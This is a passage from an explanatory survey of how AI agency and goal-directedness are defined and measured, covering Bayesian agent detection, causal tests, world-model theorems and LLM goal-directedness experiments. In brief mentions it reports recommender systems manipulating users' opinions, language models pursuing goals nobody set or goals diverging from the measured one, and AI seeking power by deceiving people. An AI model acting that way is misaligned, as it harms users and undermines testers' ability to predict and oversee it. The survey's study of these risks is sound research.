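The conclusion depends as much on the kind of device being compared with an agent as on the starting odds, and few devices move at random. Orseau and colleagues consider devices that react to the cell in front of them and to their own last move, without assuming in advance what the reactions are. If the triangle was already heading in the right direction and crosses only empty cells, their formula gives these devices a probability of 1/56 for the five moves, compared with 1/1,024 for random movement. The agents' probability also falls, to about 1/24, because the observer doesn't know how often they make mistakes or which of four coloured balloons they want. Since a device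 that just keeps going would also move in a straight line, the odds are now only a little over 2 to 1 in favour of an agent, and an observer who started at 1 to 100 should still consider a device more likely.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on longer paths:

| Path of the triangle | Better description | Approximate odds, starting from even |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
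| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy path to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the direct path to the magenta one, because the direct path also has a fairly simple description as the path of a device. This fits the idea that goal-directedness differs from skill. The random path shows that "device" is partly a default label, since neither the agent description nor the device description predicts that path well.

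On another path, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon, then turns round and goes to the green one. This is overwhelming evidence of an agent if the observer's list includes agents that change their minds, but if every agent on the list must keep one goal, a device is the better description of the same path.

The list of devices raises a similar problem. If it contains every possible computer program, some of those programs plan towards goals, so the list already includes the agents. The odds in favour of an agent then cannot rise above a fixed limit, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues consider giving slow programs less weight, which weakens this limit. But then everything may look like an agent, because the agents on the other list lose no weight for the time their planning takes. The researchers therefore also suggest a penalty for complicated goals.

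They accept that the result is a subjective probability that depends on what the observer knows and can compute. It can still be useful, just as a doctor's estimate can be useful even though it depends on her training. The method also avoids some disputes about mechanism. For example, AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well by reacting to each position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short, so an observer would do better to treat it as an agent. A realist who thinks agency requires planning would disagree. The thermostat is a borderline case because its mechanical and goal-based descriptions are about equally simple.

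*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only on small grids, and tries experiments in more complex settings. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) finds that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent, and questions whether anyone can, in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents. Its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), argues that researchers should study how thermostats behave as if they were agents, even if thermostats lack something real agents have.

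### Four choices that an observer has to make

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system is an agent unavoidably depends on an observer's choices. The paper starts from a common definition on which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. It argues that each condition requires a choice that the system itself does not settle, and it calls the four choices together a reference frame. The table shows these choices for a thermostat and for a team of AI agents that writes software, in which a coordinator divides the work among several language models.

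| Choice | Thermostat | Team of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the boundary? | Around the unit on the wall, or around the unit and the heater | Around each model, or around the whole team with its shared notes |
| What is the source of an action? | The thermostat, or the resident who chose the setting | The model that deleted a file, the coordinator that assigned the job, or the user |
| What counts as a goal? | Keeping the room at 20°C, or nothing beyond reacting to a reading | A finished program, each model's own subtask, or no goal at all |
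| What counts as adapting? | Any change in output when the temperature changes, or only a change in the rule | New plans after a failed test, or only changes to the models themselves |

Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on how she uses it. They illustrate the source of action by contrasting a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. In less obvious cases, whether a system counts as the source of its action depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model.

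They consider goals perhaps the most important condition. Shah showed that any behaviour fits some utility function, so an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to decide whether a system has a goal. Observers can also disagree about whether a system adapts. If a fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, one observer can call it flexible because the outputs vary, and another can call it rigid because the rule stays the same.

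Kagan and colleagues reply that this view "makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", so agency would not be an objective feature of anything. They propose a necessary condition for agency based on how a system processes information. A Class I system reacts to its present input and has no memory. A Class II system has memory but follows a fixed rule. A Class III system also changes its rule in response to its own past outputs. They hold that only a Class III system could be an agent.

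Their condition also depends on a frame. They put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, but engineers use "bang-bang" for any controller that switches something fully on or off. A typical thermostat might turn the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C. At 20°C, whether the heating is on depends on which limit the room reached last. Whether the thermostat has a memory therefore depends on whether the observer treats the position of the switch as part of its internal state or as an input.

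The line between Class II and Class III can move in the same way. In the simplest Class III system, a rule *T* produces the output *R*, and a second rule *G* then updates *T*:

*T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ).

But *G* itself never changes. If the observer counts *T* as part of the system's memory, the system has a memory and a fixed rule, so it belongs in Class II. Abel and colleagues make the same point about adapting.

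Their argument has gaps too. They offer no mathematical definition of a frame and no formal proof. For the source of action, they claim only that two plausible frames lead to opposite answers in some cases, so all plausible frames may still lead to the same answer for other systems. This is probably true of a cat hunting a bird, but not of a thermostat.

A property can depend on a frame and still be real. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both speeds are facts about her, and adding the train's speed converts the first into the second. Similarly, once an observer has fixed the frame, the system's behaviour determines whether it counts as an agent, but we lack a rule for converting verdicts from one frame to another. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who study agency through causal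 models, give the example of a gardener whose sprinkler has broken. He has no agency in a model that includes only the sprinkler and the grass, but he may have it in a model that includes his walks around the garden.

Kagan and colleagues have a stronger case against calling these choices "arbitrary", as Abel and colleagues do. If all frames were equally good, a company could escape a rule about AI agents by drawing the boundary around each small part of a team. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest predictive or explanatory power as one possible principle.

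The philosopher Jonathan Bennett offers a more specific standard in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no mechanical account is likely to reveal what these cases have in common. The description "it is looking for food" unites them and helps us predict new ones. A simple thermostat fails this standard because one mechanism explains everything it does. A team of AI agents passes if its members reach the same result by different routes, for example when others take over the work of a member that somebody has switched off. The whole team is then a better unit for prediction than any one model. The test depends on how the team responds to a change from outside, which is also the starting point for causal tests of agency.

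### Four lists of traits

The other question is whether agency is a single property. Ngo lists six traits that make a system more goal-directed. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, lists five dimensions, and MacDermott and colleagues discuss eight. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper that they updated in July 2026, list seven capacities. The table groups similar traits, although their definitions do not match exactly.

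| What the trait concerns | Ngo | Dung | MacDermott and colleagues | Chai and Railton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picturing the world and itself | Self-awareness | Intentionality, in part | – | Representation |
| Choosing by outcomes | Consequentialism | Goal-directedness | Assumed throughout | Goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making |
| Thinking ahead | Planning | Planning | – | Planning and self-monitoring |
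| Adjusting to change | Flexibility | Autonomy, in part | Adaptation: speed, effectiveness, robustness, retargetability | Learning |
| Keeping to one aim | Coherence | – | Coherence, self-preservation | – |
| Acting without help | – | Autonomy | – | Autonomy |
| Options and effects | – | Efficacy | Degrees of freedom, influence | – |
| Size of the goals | Scale | – | – | – |

Retargetability is how well a system adapts when its goal changes. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without relying on somebody else. Dung uses "intentionality" to mean acting for reasons, which may require a system to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

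All four accounts treat agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, and all include choosing actions for their outcomes and adjusting to change. They differ on whether evidence of agency should come from a system's behaviour or its internals. MacDermott and colleagues define their traits by causal relationships that experimenters could test from outside the system. Ngo wants to examine a system's thinking, because a system with limited ability may fail to take the best actions for its goal, which may make its behaviour misleading.

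Dung uses both kinds of evidence. A system is minimally goal-directed if attributing goals to it helps us predict, understand or control it. To be highly goal-directed, it must represent how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them, rather than just repeating actions that worked before. To test for this difference, psychologists train a rat to press a lever for food and then make that food unpleasant to it. If the rat presses less, even before it gets the food from the lever again, the outcome was guiding it; if it presses as much as before, it was acting from habit.

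The accounts also differ on how closely the traits are connected. Dung holds that an agent must be at least minimally goal-directed, but considers the other four dimensions independent in principle. Chai and Railton think their seven capacities form a connected whole, because together they let a system pursue a goal over time. They attribute at least a low level of agency to a sponge larva, which swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place to settle, and to a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. They distinguish both from a grain of sand in a current, even if the sand traces a similar path.

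These positions are compatible, since traits that are separate in principle may still occur together in practice. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that evolution probably selected for all their dimensions of agency at once in animals, but that developers of artificial systems need not do the same. Agency may therefore be effectively one property in animals but not in AI.

Applied to the three example systems, the traits give these profiles:

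| | Thermostat | Chess engine | Language model on a long software task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picturing the world and itself | A temperature reading | The board, but not itself | Files and test results, and a record of its own actions |
| Choosing by outcomes | No | Yes, within the game | Disputed |
| Thinking ahead | No | Many moves | Hours of work |
| Adjusting to change | Switches the heating | Answers any legal move | Revises failed code and takes on new tasks |
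| Keeping to one aim | Always | Always | Less reliably |
| Acting without help | For years | For one game | For hours after an instruction |
| Options and effects | One heater | One board | Whatever its tools allow |
| Size of the goals | One room, now | One game | Unknown |

On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If we apply this rule to this longer list, neither the language model nor the chess engine ranks above the other, because the engine keeps to its aim more reliably but the model can do much more. A single score for agency would hide such differences. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar comparison between AlphaGo and humans.

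A system's profile can also change while its network stays the same. Dung rated language models low on autonomy and efficacy because they waited for a prompt and produced only text. Given tools and a long task, the same network can work for hours and change files by itself. The profile therefore depends on whether the system's boundary includes the tools, so the choice of frame affects the dimensions too.

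Dung considers autonomy, efficacy and planning important for the risk that an AI will seek power, because a system that depends on people to prompt it and carry out its plans gives them a chance to stop. He warns that such a system might still deceive them or find ways to become less dependent. Only Ngo's list has a separate entry for the size of a system's goals, which Gallow's milk delivery example showed to be crucial. That entry is also the hardest to fill in for the language model, because a model whose only goal is to pass a test could write the same code as one with a much larger goal.

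## What must a system contain to pursue goals in changing conditions?

All four lists of traits include adjusting to change, which can be studied mathematically. Researchers based mainly at Google DeepMind have used this trait to define agents. They have also proved that a system that copes with enough changes must contain information about how its surroundings work.

### Causal graphs and a rewired thermostat

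A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Each variable's mechanism is the rule by which it depends on its causes. An intervention replaces one mechanism from outside and leaves the others unchanged. In Levine's example, seeing smoke is evidence of a fire, but making smoke with a smoke machine does not make a fire more likely. Records of past fires alone cannot show this, because the same statistics could arise if smoke caused fire.

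Suppose somebody wires a heating thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the air conditioner on, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat keeps it running. A thermostat holds a temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same, whereas a person who found the heating and cooling controls swapped would soon press the other button.

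### Behaviour that depends on its consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become thriftier. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider. Orseau's method for telling agents from devices considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake the rock for an agent.

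The thermostat alone is not an agent under this definition. But if its designers had known that it would control an air conditioner, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same is usually true of reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but the finished policy does not adapt. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight rather than a defect, because simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

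A chess engine is much like the thermostat. If the rules changed, it would keep planning by the old ones until somebody supplied the new ones. Language models are harder to classify. Their networks are also fixed after training, but a model may stop using a command after reading in its instructions that the command now deletes files. MacDermott and colleagues borrow Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They think language models probably belong in the last group, because they can learn from prompts.

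### Finding an agent by experiment

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It can choose left or right, but there is ice, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

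0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. So it chooses right.

The ordinary causal graph runs from the mouse's choice to its position, and from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a node for the mechanism behind each variable: the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the placing of the cheese. The experimenter then works through these steps:

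1. Change one mechanism at a time, hold the others fixed, and see what responds. If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse starts choosing left. It also does so if the ice usually sends it the wrong way. Its policy therefore responds to both the cheese and the ice.
2. Make the chance of getting the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse no longer responds to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
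3. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice. Now it stops responding to the placing of the cheese as well, so it had been responding because of what its choice would bring about.
4. Label the mouse's choice as a decision and getting the cheese as the utility that the decision serves. Decisions and utilities connected in this way belong to the same agent.

The mouse must be able to learn about each change, for instance over many trials. If the cheese were moved just once, without warning, the mouse could find it only by luck.

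Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under certain assumptions. The most demanding are that experimenters can change every mechanism as they like, and that agents maximise expected utility after every change. But a real system might notice a change and respond badly. The procedure also assumes that different agents have separate utilities. If a robot and a human share a utility, the procedure merges them into a single agent.

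One application corrects a mistake about recommender systems, which may learn to push users towards extreme views because this makes their clicks easier to predict. In 2021, Tom Everitt, who also worked on the procedure, and others considered preventing this by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. Their diagram had no arrow from the user's changed opinions to the reward, so the system seemed to have no reason to change them.

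But developers commonly build such user models from records of past clicks. If recommendations began to affect people's opinions differently, the records would change, which would change the predictions and then the policy that training produced. The system would be adapting to its own effect on people's opinions, which is the distinguishing feature of a system trying to influence them. The original diagram could not show this because it had no nodes for mechanisms. The remedy may still work if the predictions come from some other source, but the diagram doesn't show whether they do.

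As Abel and colleagues would expect, the results depend on the frame. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" uses these predictions to choose actions. The procedure finds two agents in a detailed graph of this system but only one in a coarser graph. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a more serious objection. The procedure doesn't define which variables count as mechanisms, and one can draw essentially the same causal model with or without them, but the procedure finds an agent only in the version that includes them. This hardly matters for a mouse, but anyone testing a language model would first have to decide what its mechanisms are and then find a way to change each of them.

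### What an agent's choice of treatment reveals

People often interpret a theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 as showing that every good controller of a system must contain a model of it. They proved something much weaker, because a rule that prescribes the same action in every state can count as a model. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove something closer to the popular interpretation.

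They measure how well an agent adapts by its regret, the expected utility it loses by not following the best policy:

δ = E[*U* | best policy] − E[*U* | agent's policy].

If the best policy would cure 80% of patients and the agent cures 75%, its regret is 0.05.

Levine explains the proof with an agent that chooses between two treatments. Suppose drug A cures only resistant infections and drug B cures only ordinary ones. The agent scores 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise, and it cannot see which kind of infection a patient has. Experimenters want to know what its choices imply about the effect of earlier antibiotics.

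1. They give every patient antibiotics beforehand and tell the agent so. It chooses drug A. If *r* is the share of infections that are then resistant, *r* must be more than a half, but they do not know how much more.
2. They then treat only a fraction *q* of patients this way and make sure that all the others have ordinary infections. Drug A now cures a share *qr* of patients, and drug B cures 1 − *qr*.
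3. They lower *q* gradually from 1. At *q* = 0.625, the agent switches to drug B.
4. At that point the two drugs must be equally good, so *qr* = 1 − *qr*, and *r* = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

They repeat the experiment without antibiotics. The agent now starts with drug B, so they mix in patients with resistant infections, and the agent switches when *q* falls to about 0.71. This implies that 30% of infections are resistant without antibiotics. The agent's choices therefore reflect both that antibiotics cause resistance and how large the effect is, even though nobody has asked it about either.

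The experimenters can estimate *r* less precisely if the agent is imperfect. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 may choose either drug whenever their cure rates are within five percentage points of each other. It could then switch anywhere between *q* = 0.59 and *q* = 0.66, and the experimenters would put *r* between 0.76 and 0.84. Halving that limit on regret would roughly halve the error.

Richens and Everitt prove that repeating this trick recovers the exact causal graph of every variable that affects the agent's utility, and all the probabilities in it, if the agent has no regret under any of a large set of interventions. This holds for almost all decision problems that meet their assumptions. If the agent's regret is at most δ, the trick recovers an approximate model that may omit weak causal links, with an error that grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, anyone with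 an accurate causal model can work out a good policy for any utility function over the same variables, so the knowledge that lets an agent pursue one goal robustly would serve a different goal just as well.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The experimenters know the agent's utility function.
- The agent's decision does not change the variables that determine how good the decision is. Diagnosis meets this condition, because labelling a scan does not alter the tumour. Most robotics and software work does not. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can do without this condition.
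- No single decision is best in all conditions. Otherwise the agent would not need to know anything.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place. This is less of a restriction than it seems, because an agent that copes without the information could simply ignore it.
- The agent has low regret under local interventions on every variable, and mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a constant, or hides one of the agent's observations.

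The last condition is the hardest to meet. A doctor who moves to a new ward may cope with unfamiliar treatments but not with every possible change to every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model.

### New goals in the same world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the world fixed and changes the goal. The agent's actions do affect its surroundings. The world has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either complete a series of repairs or find an engineer. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of reaching each goal is at least 1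 − δ times the best possible chance.

Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 30% of the time. Experimenters tell the robot to push the door 100 times and offer it two ways to succeed: the door opens at most *r* times, or it opens more than *r* times. They repeat this with different values of *r* and record which outcome the robot pursues. A perfect robot pursues "more than *r*" when *r* is 29 or lower and "at most *r*" when *r* is 30 or higher, because the median number of openings is 30. The experimenters can therefore use the value of *r* at which the robot switches to estimate the probability to within about one percentage point.

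For an imperfect agent, let *P* be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state, and let *P̂* be the estimate from the agent's policy. Then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If *P* is 0.3 and the robot succeeds only half as often as it could, the error is at most 0.09 for chains of 101 sub-goals and 0.046 for chains of 401. This limit shrinks as 1/√*n*, so making the chains four times as long halves it. It shrinks faster for a nearly perfect agent. If the chains are long enough, even the behavior of an agent that usually fails determines an accurate model.

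The guarantee is weak for rare events. With *P* = 0.001, chains of 101 sub-goals and the same failure rate, the error could be as large as 0.006, six times the probability, so a system could meet the standard without having learned anything about a one-in-a-thousand accident.

Short-sighted agents do not need a world model. An agent that must reach every goal on its next step needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can learn anything about the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy. This is a mathematical reason to treat far-sightedness as important.

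| | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The conditions | The goal |
| Do actions change the surroundings? | No | Yes |
| What the policies determine | Which variables cause which, and how strongly | How likely each next state is after each action |
| Error | Grows in proportion to regret, if regret is small | Shrinks as 1/√*n* |

An agent needs more knowledge to cope with new conditions than to cope with new goals. As long as smoke and fire always appear together, an agent can pursue any goal without knowing which causes the other. If somebody brings in a machine that makes smoke without fire, the agent needs to know.

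Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still shrank as about 1/√*n*. Even this small world has up to 2,000 transition probabilities, so the method would need much more development before it could recover a useful model from an AI that works on real software. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to cover randomness and agents that cannot see everything.

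### A world model is not a goal

The theorems do not show that an agent stores its world model in any explicit form, or plans with it. You could work out a good deal about the moon's orbit from a long enough tide table, but no entry in the table stands for the moon. The term "world model" is also loose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that people use it for many kinds of system, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model.

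Researchers must look inside a system for evidence that it has an explicit model. Richens and Everitt discuss an experiment on a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found and altered a representation of the board inside the network. Its predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training. This shows that the network used the representation, which neither theorem could have shown.

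Having a world model also does not give a system goals. Both proofs assume an agent that is good at pursuing goals and show that its policy contains a model, but they do not show that a system with a model must pursue goals. Shah's twitching robot understands the world perfectly but pursues no goals. Because this separation is possible, some researchers hope to build non-agentic AI from world models.

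Both theorems also take the goal as an input rather than recovering it. You can work out a good policy for a system from its goal and world model. You can learn something about its goal from its policy and world model, and you can recover a world model from its policy and goal. If you know only its policy, its goal and world model both remain unknown.

In the drug experiment, the agent that switched at *q* = 0.625 might value all cures equally and believe that antibiotics make 80% of infections resistant. Or it might believe that they make every infection resistant, but value a cure with drug A only 0.6 times as much as a cure with the other drug because of side effects. It would still switch at *q* = 0.625, where 0.6*q* = 1 − *q*. The experimenters could distinguish these possibilities by fixing the share of resistant infections and telling the agent what it is. The first agent would switch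 drugs when the share was 50%, and the second when it was 62.5%. This works only if the agent believes them. Levine notes that without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the goal and the world model from behaviour, even in principle.

### Two world models that fit the same data

Knowing an AI's goal is not always enough to predict its behaviour in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this under assumptions that favour the observer. It assumes that the AI has a world model, maximises a utility that observers can measure, and has learned the true effects of its actions in the conditions where they watch it.

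Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients of five equally common types. Observers have complete data on how each treatment turns out at the patients' natural blood pressure. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients on a second drug, which fixes everybody's blood pressure at a level that only two of the five types have naturally. The data show how those two types respond at that level, but not how the other three would. The AI's world model has to fill the gap somehow, and at least two ways of doing so fit all the data:

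| Chance of a good outcome | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, without the second drug | 40% | 60% | Treatment 2 |
| With the second drug, according to one world model | 20% | 80% | Treatment 2 |
| With the second drug, according to another | 80% | 40% | Treatment 1 |

An observer who has watched the AI choose treatment 2 for years cannot tell which treatment it will choose for the new patients, because treatment 2 could be anything from 40 percentage points worse to 80 points better across the world models that fit the data.

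Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which observers can rule out a choice by an AI after a known intervention. Observers are more likely to be able to do this if the new conditions were already common in the data, and evidence from several environments narrows the range of possible choices further. If the AI learns that something has changed but not how, observers cannot rule out any choice, whatever they have seen before.

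Bellot and colleagues' result is compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem, in which behaviour reveals the causal model, because that theorem assumes that somebody has seen what the agent does under every intervention. Bellot and colleagues consider an observer who has seen only some interventions, as is the case for people who test an AI before its release. These testers learn more from changing the conditions than from repeating a test, but they still have to extrapolate to the conditions they left out.

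The range widens further if the AI has learned a goal slightly different from the one observers measure. Suppose it counts at least 90% of real recoveries as successes but judges the remaining cases by its own standard. By that standard, treatment 2 could be up to 64 points worse than treatment 1, instead of 40. If observers know nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the measured one, they cannot use its past behaviour to predict anything about new conditions. This is one reason to look for evidence about the goal itself, for instance in experiments that score how language models pursue goals.

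## Can the goals of AI models be measured?

An experimenter can propose a goal and check how well it predicts what a system does, though behaviour alone does not reveal an unknown goal. This approach follows Dennett's intentional stance. In 2024, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* turned the check into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Later measures either build on MEG or try to correct it.

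### Scoring a mouse

A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor. There is cheese at one end, on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can smell which. To find out how far it is aiming at the cheese, we need a prediction of what a cheese-seeking mouse would do. It would be too strict to predict that it always reaches the cheese, because a clumsy mouse can want cheese too. MEG therefore uses a family of predictions, one for each level of success, and makes each of them as random as that level of success allows. For a single choice, the predicted probability of option *d* is

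*p*(*d*) = exp(β E[*U* | *d*]) / Σ exp(β E[*U* | *d′*]),

where E[*U* | *d*] is the expected utility of choosing *d*, the sum covers all the options, and β measures how reliably the mouse picks the better one. If β is 0, it chooses at random, and as β grows, it almost always goes to the cheese.

The score compares the best prediction in the family with a random guess:

MEG = max E[ Σ ( log₂ *p*(*d*) − log₂(1/*n*) ) ].

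The sum covers all the system's decisions, *n* is the number of options in each, and E is an average over what the system really does. If the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time, the best prediction also says 90%, and the score is

0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 1 ≈ 0.53 bits.

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, because the mouse has more opportunities to show its goal. Over ten two-way choices, it can score up to 10 bits.

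An experimenter who doesn't know an agent's goal can score its behavior against many utility functions and keep the highest score. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* tests this on an agent that crosses a windy grid to a goal area beside a cliff. As the goal area grew from one square to four, the agent's score for its real goal fell, because many ways of behaving would now succeed and success was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing that goal. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, as it would if they were its only goal.

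The measurement depends on which outcomes the experimenter considers. If they include the system's own actions, any system without randomness gets the maximum score, for the same reason that Shah's thermostat is a perfect maximiser. Measuring how far a language model aims at the text it writes would therefore be pointless. The experimenter has to choose something in the world that the text affects, and be able to run many alternative policies in that world. This is easy on a small grid but may be impractical anywhere else.

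### Ability and willingness

A mouse that finds the cheese 90% of the time might have a poor sense of smell, or it might not care very much. MEG gives it 0.53 either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

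(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to build a tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average height of 14 cm. The model is able to build a 17 cm tower but builds a 16 cm one, so its score is 2/3. A weaker model that could build at most 16 cm would score 1 for the same tower.

Everitt and colleagues set four tasks in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high.

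| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks, then build the highest possible two-block tower | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | The same, but also build the towers, while 20% of actions go wrong and random Wikipedia passages interrupt | As above, plus building a specified pair of towers |
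| Combined | The same, but measure the blocks first | All of these |

The researchers tested each ability alone to estimate what a model could achieve if it made full use of its abilities. For the first task, they recorded a model's errors when it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

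They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though even these two seemed to fall a little short whenever they had to measure the blocks. The models usually fell short by measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when finding the height was only the first step of a larger task.

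Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each and got 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 cm for the tallest three. A single reading is typically off by about 10%, or roughly a centimetre here, so these numbers hardly show which block is tallest. Averaging four readings of each block would have halved the error. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it went ahead without them and built poor towers.

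The score measures something other than skill. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building specified towers, but no better than the others when it also had to plan them, so it scored lower than some less able models. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, though it still fell well short of what it could do, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse.

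The Gemini models generally did better when Everitt and colleagues led them through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation than when the models had to manage the whole task themselves. Losing track in long conversations therefore does not fully explain why they did worse on the whole task.

It is harder to rule out that a model is pursuing some other goal. Developers may train models to give short answers and finish promptly, and a model that had learned to value brevity would have a reason to skip measurements. A low score therefore shows that a model is not fully pursuing the goal in its prompt, but not that it lacks goals.

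All eight models now belong to earlier generations, and the experiment left out reasoning models, which kept generating the environment's replies themselves instead of waiting for them. The results are therefore better evidence that the method works than of how today's models would score.

### A key that opens nothing

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for goals that the prompt had not set, and also looked inside the model. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. The model received a complete map of a maze as text and had to reach a goal square, one move at a time. The mazes were square grids with 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares a side and six wall densities, from an open field to a maze with no loops. The study used ten grids for each combination of size and density and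 ran the model ten times on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs.

The model's moves got worse as the mazes got harder. About 97% of moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. All were optimal on open grids, and 67% were in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was responding to the task and not to quirks of the layout.

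Arghal and colleagues then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, which made the key useless, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%. On average, 97% of the moves were optimal, and 75% of the others went towards the key.

A third kind of maze had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them. A model unaffected by the key would take each route about half the time, but this one picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in identical mazes without a key, but with about 100 pairs of runs this gap could easily be chance.

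Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games, and that the instructions did not fully suppress this association. If so, the model has a weak tendency to pursue something nobody asked it to pursue. The behaviour could also be a habit that serves no goal. Researchers could adapt the rat experiment that separates habits from goals by telling the model that picking up the key will make it lose the game, then checking whether it avoids the key.

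### Maps and plans inside the model

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post from a research project at MIRI, calls a system behaviourally goal-directed if it passes Dennett's test. It calls a system mechanistically goal-directed if we can divide its workings into a goal and a process that pursues that goal. A program that solves mazes could take the same path whether it searches through the possible routes or follows good rules of thumb.

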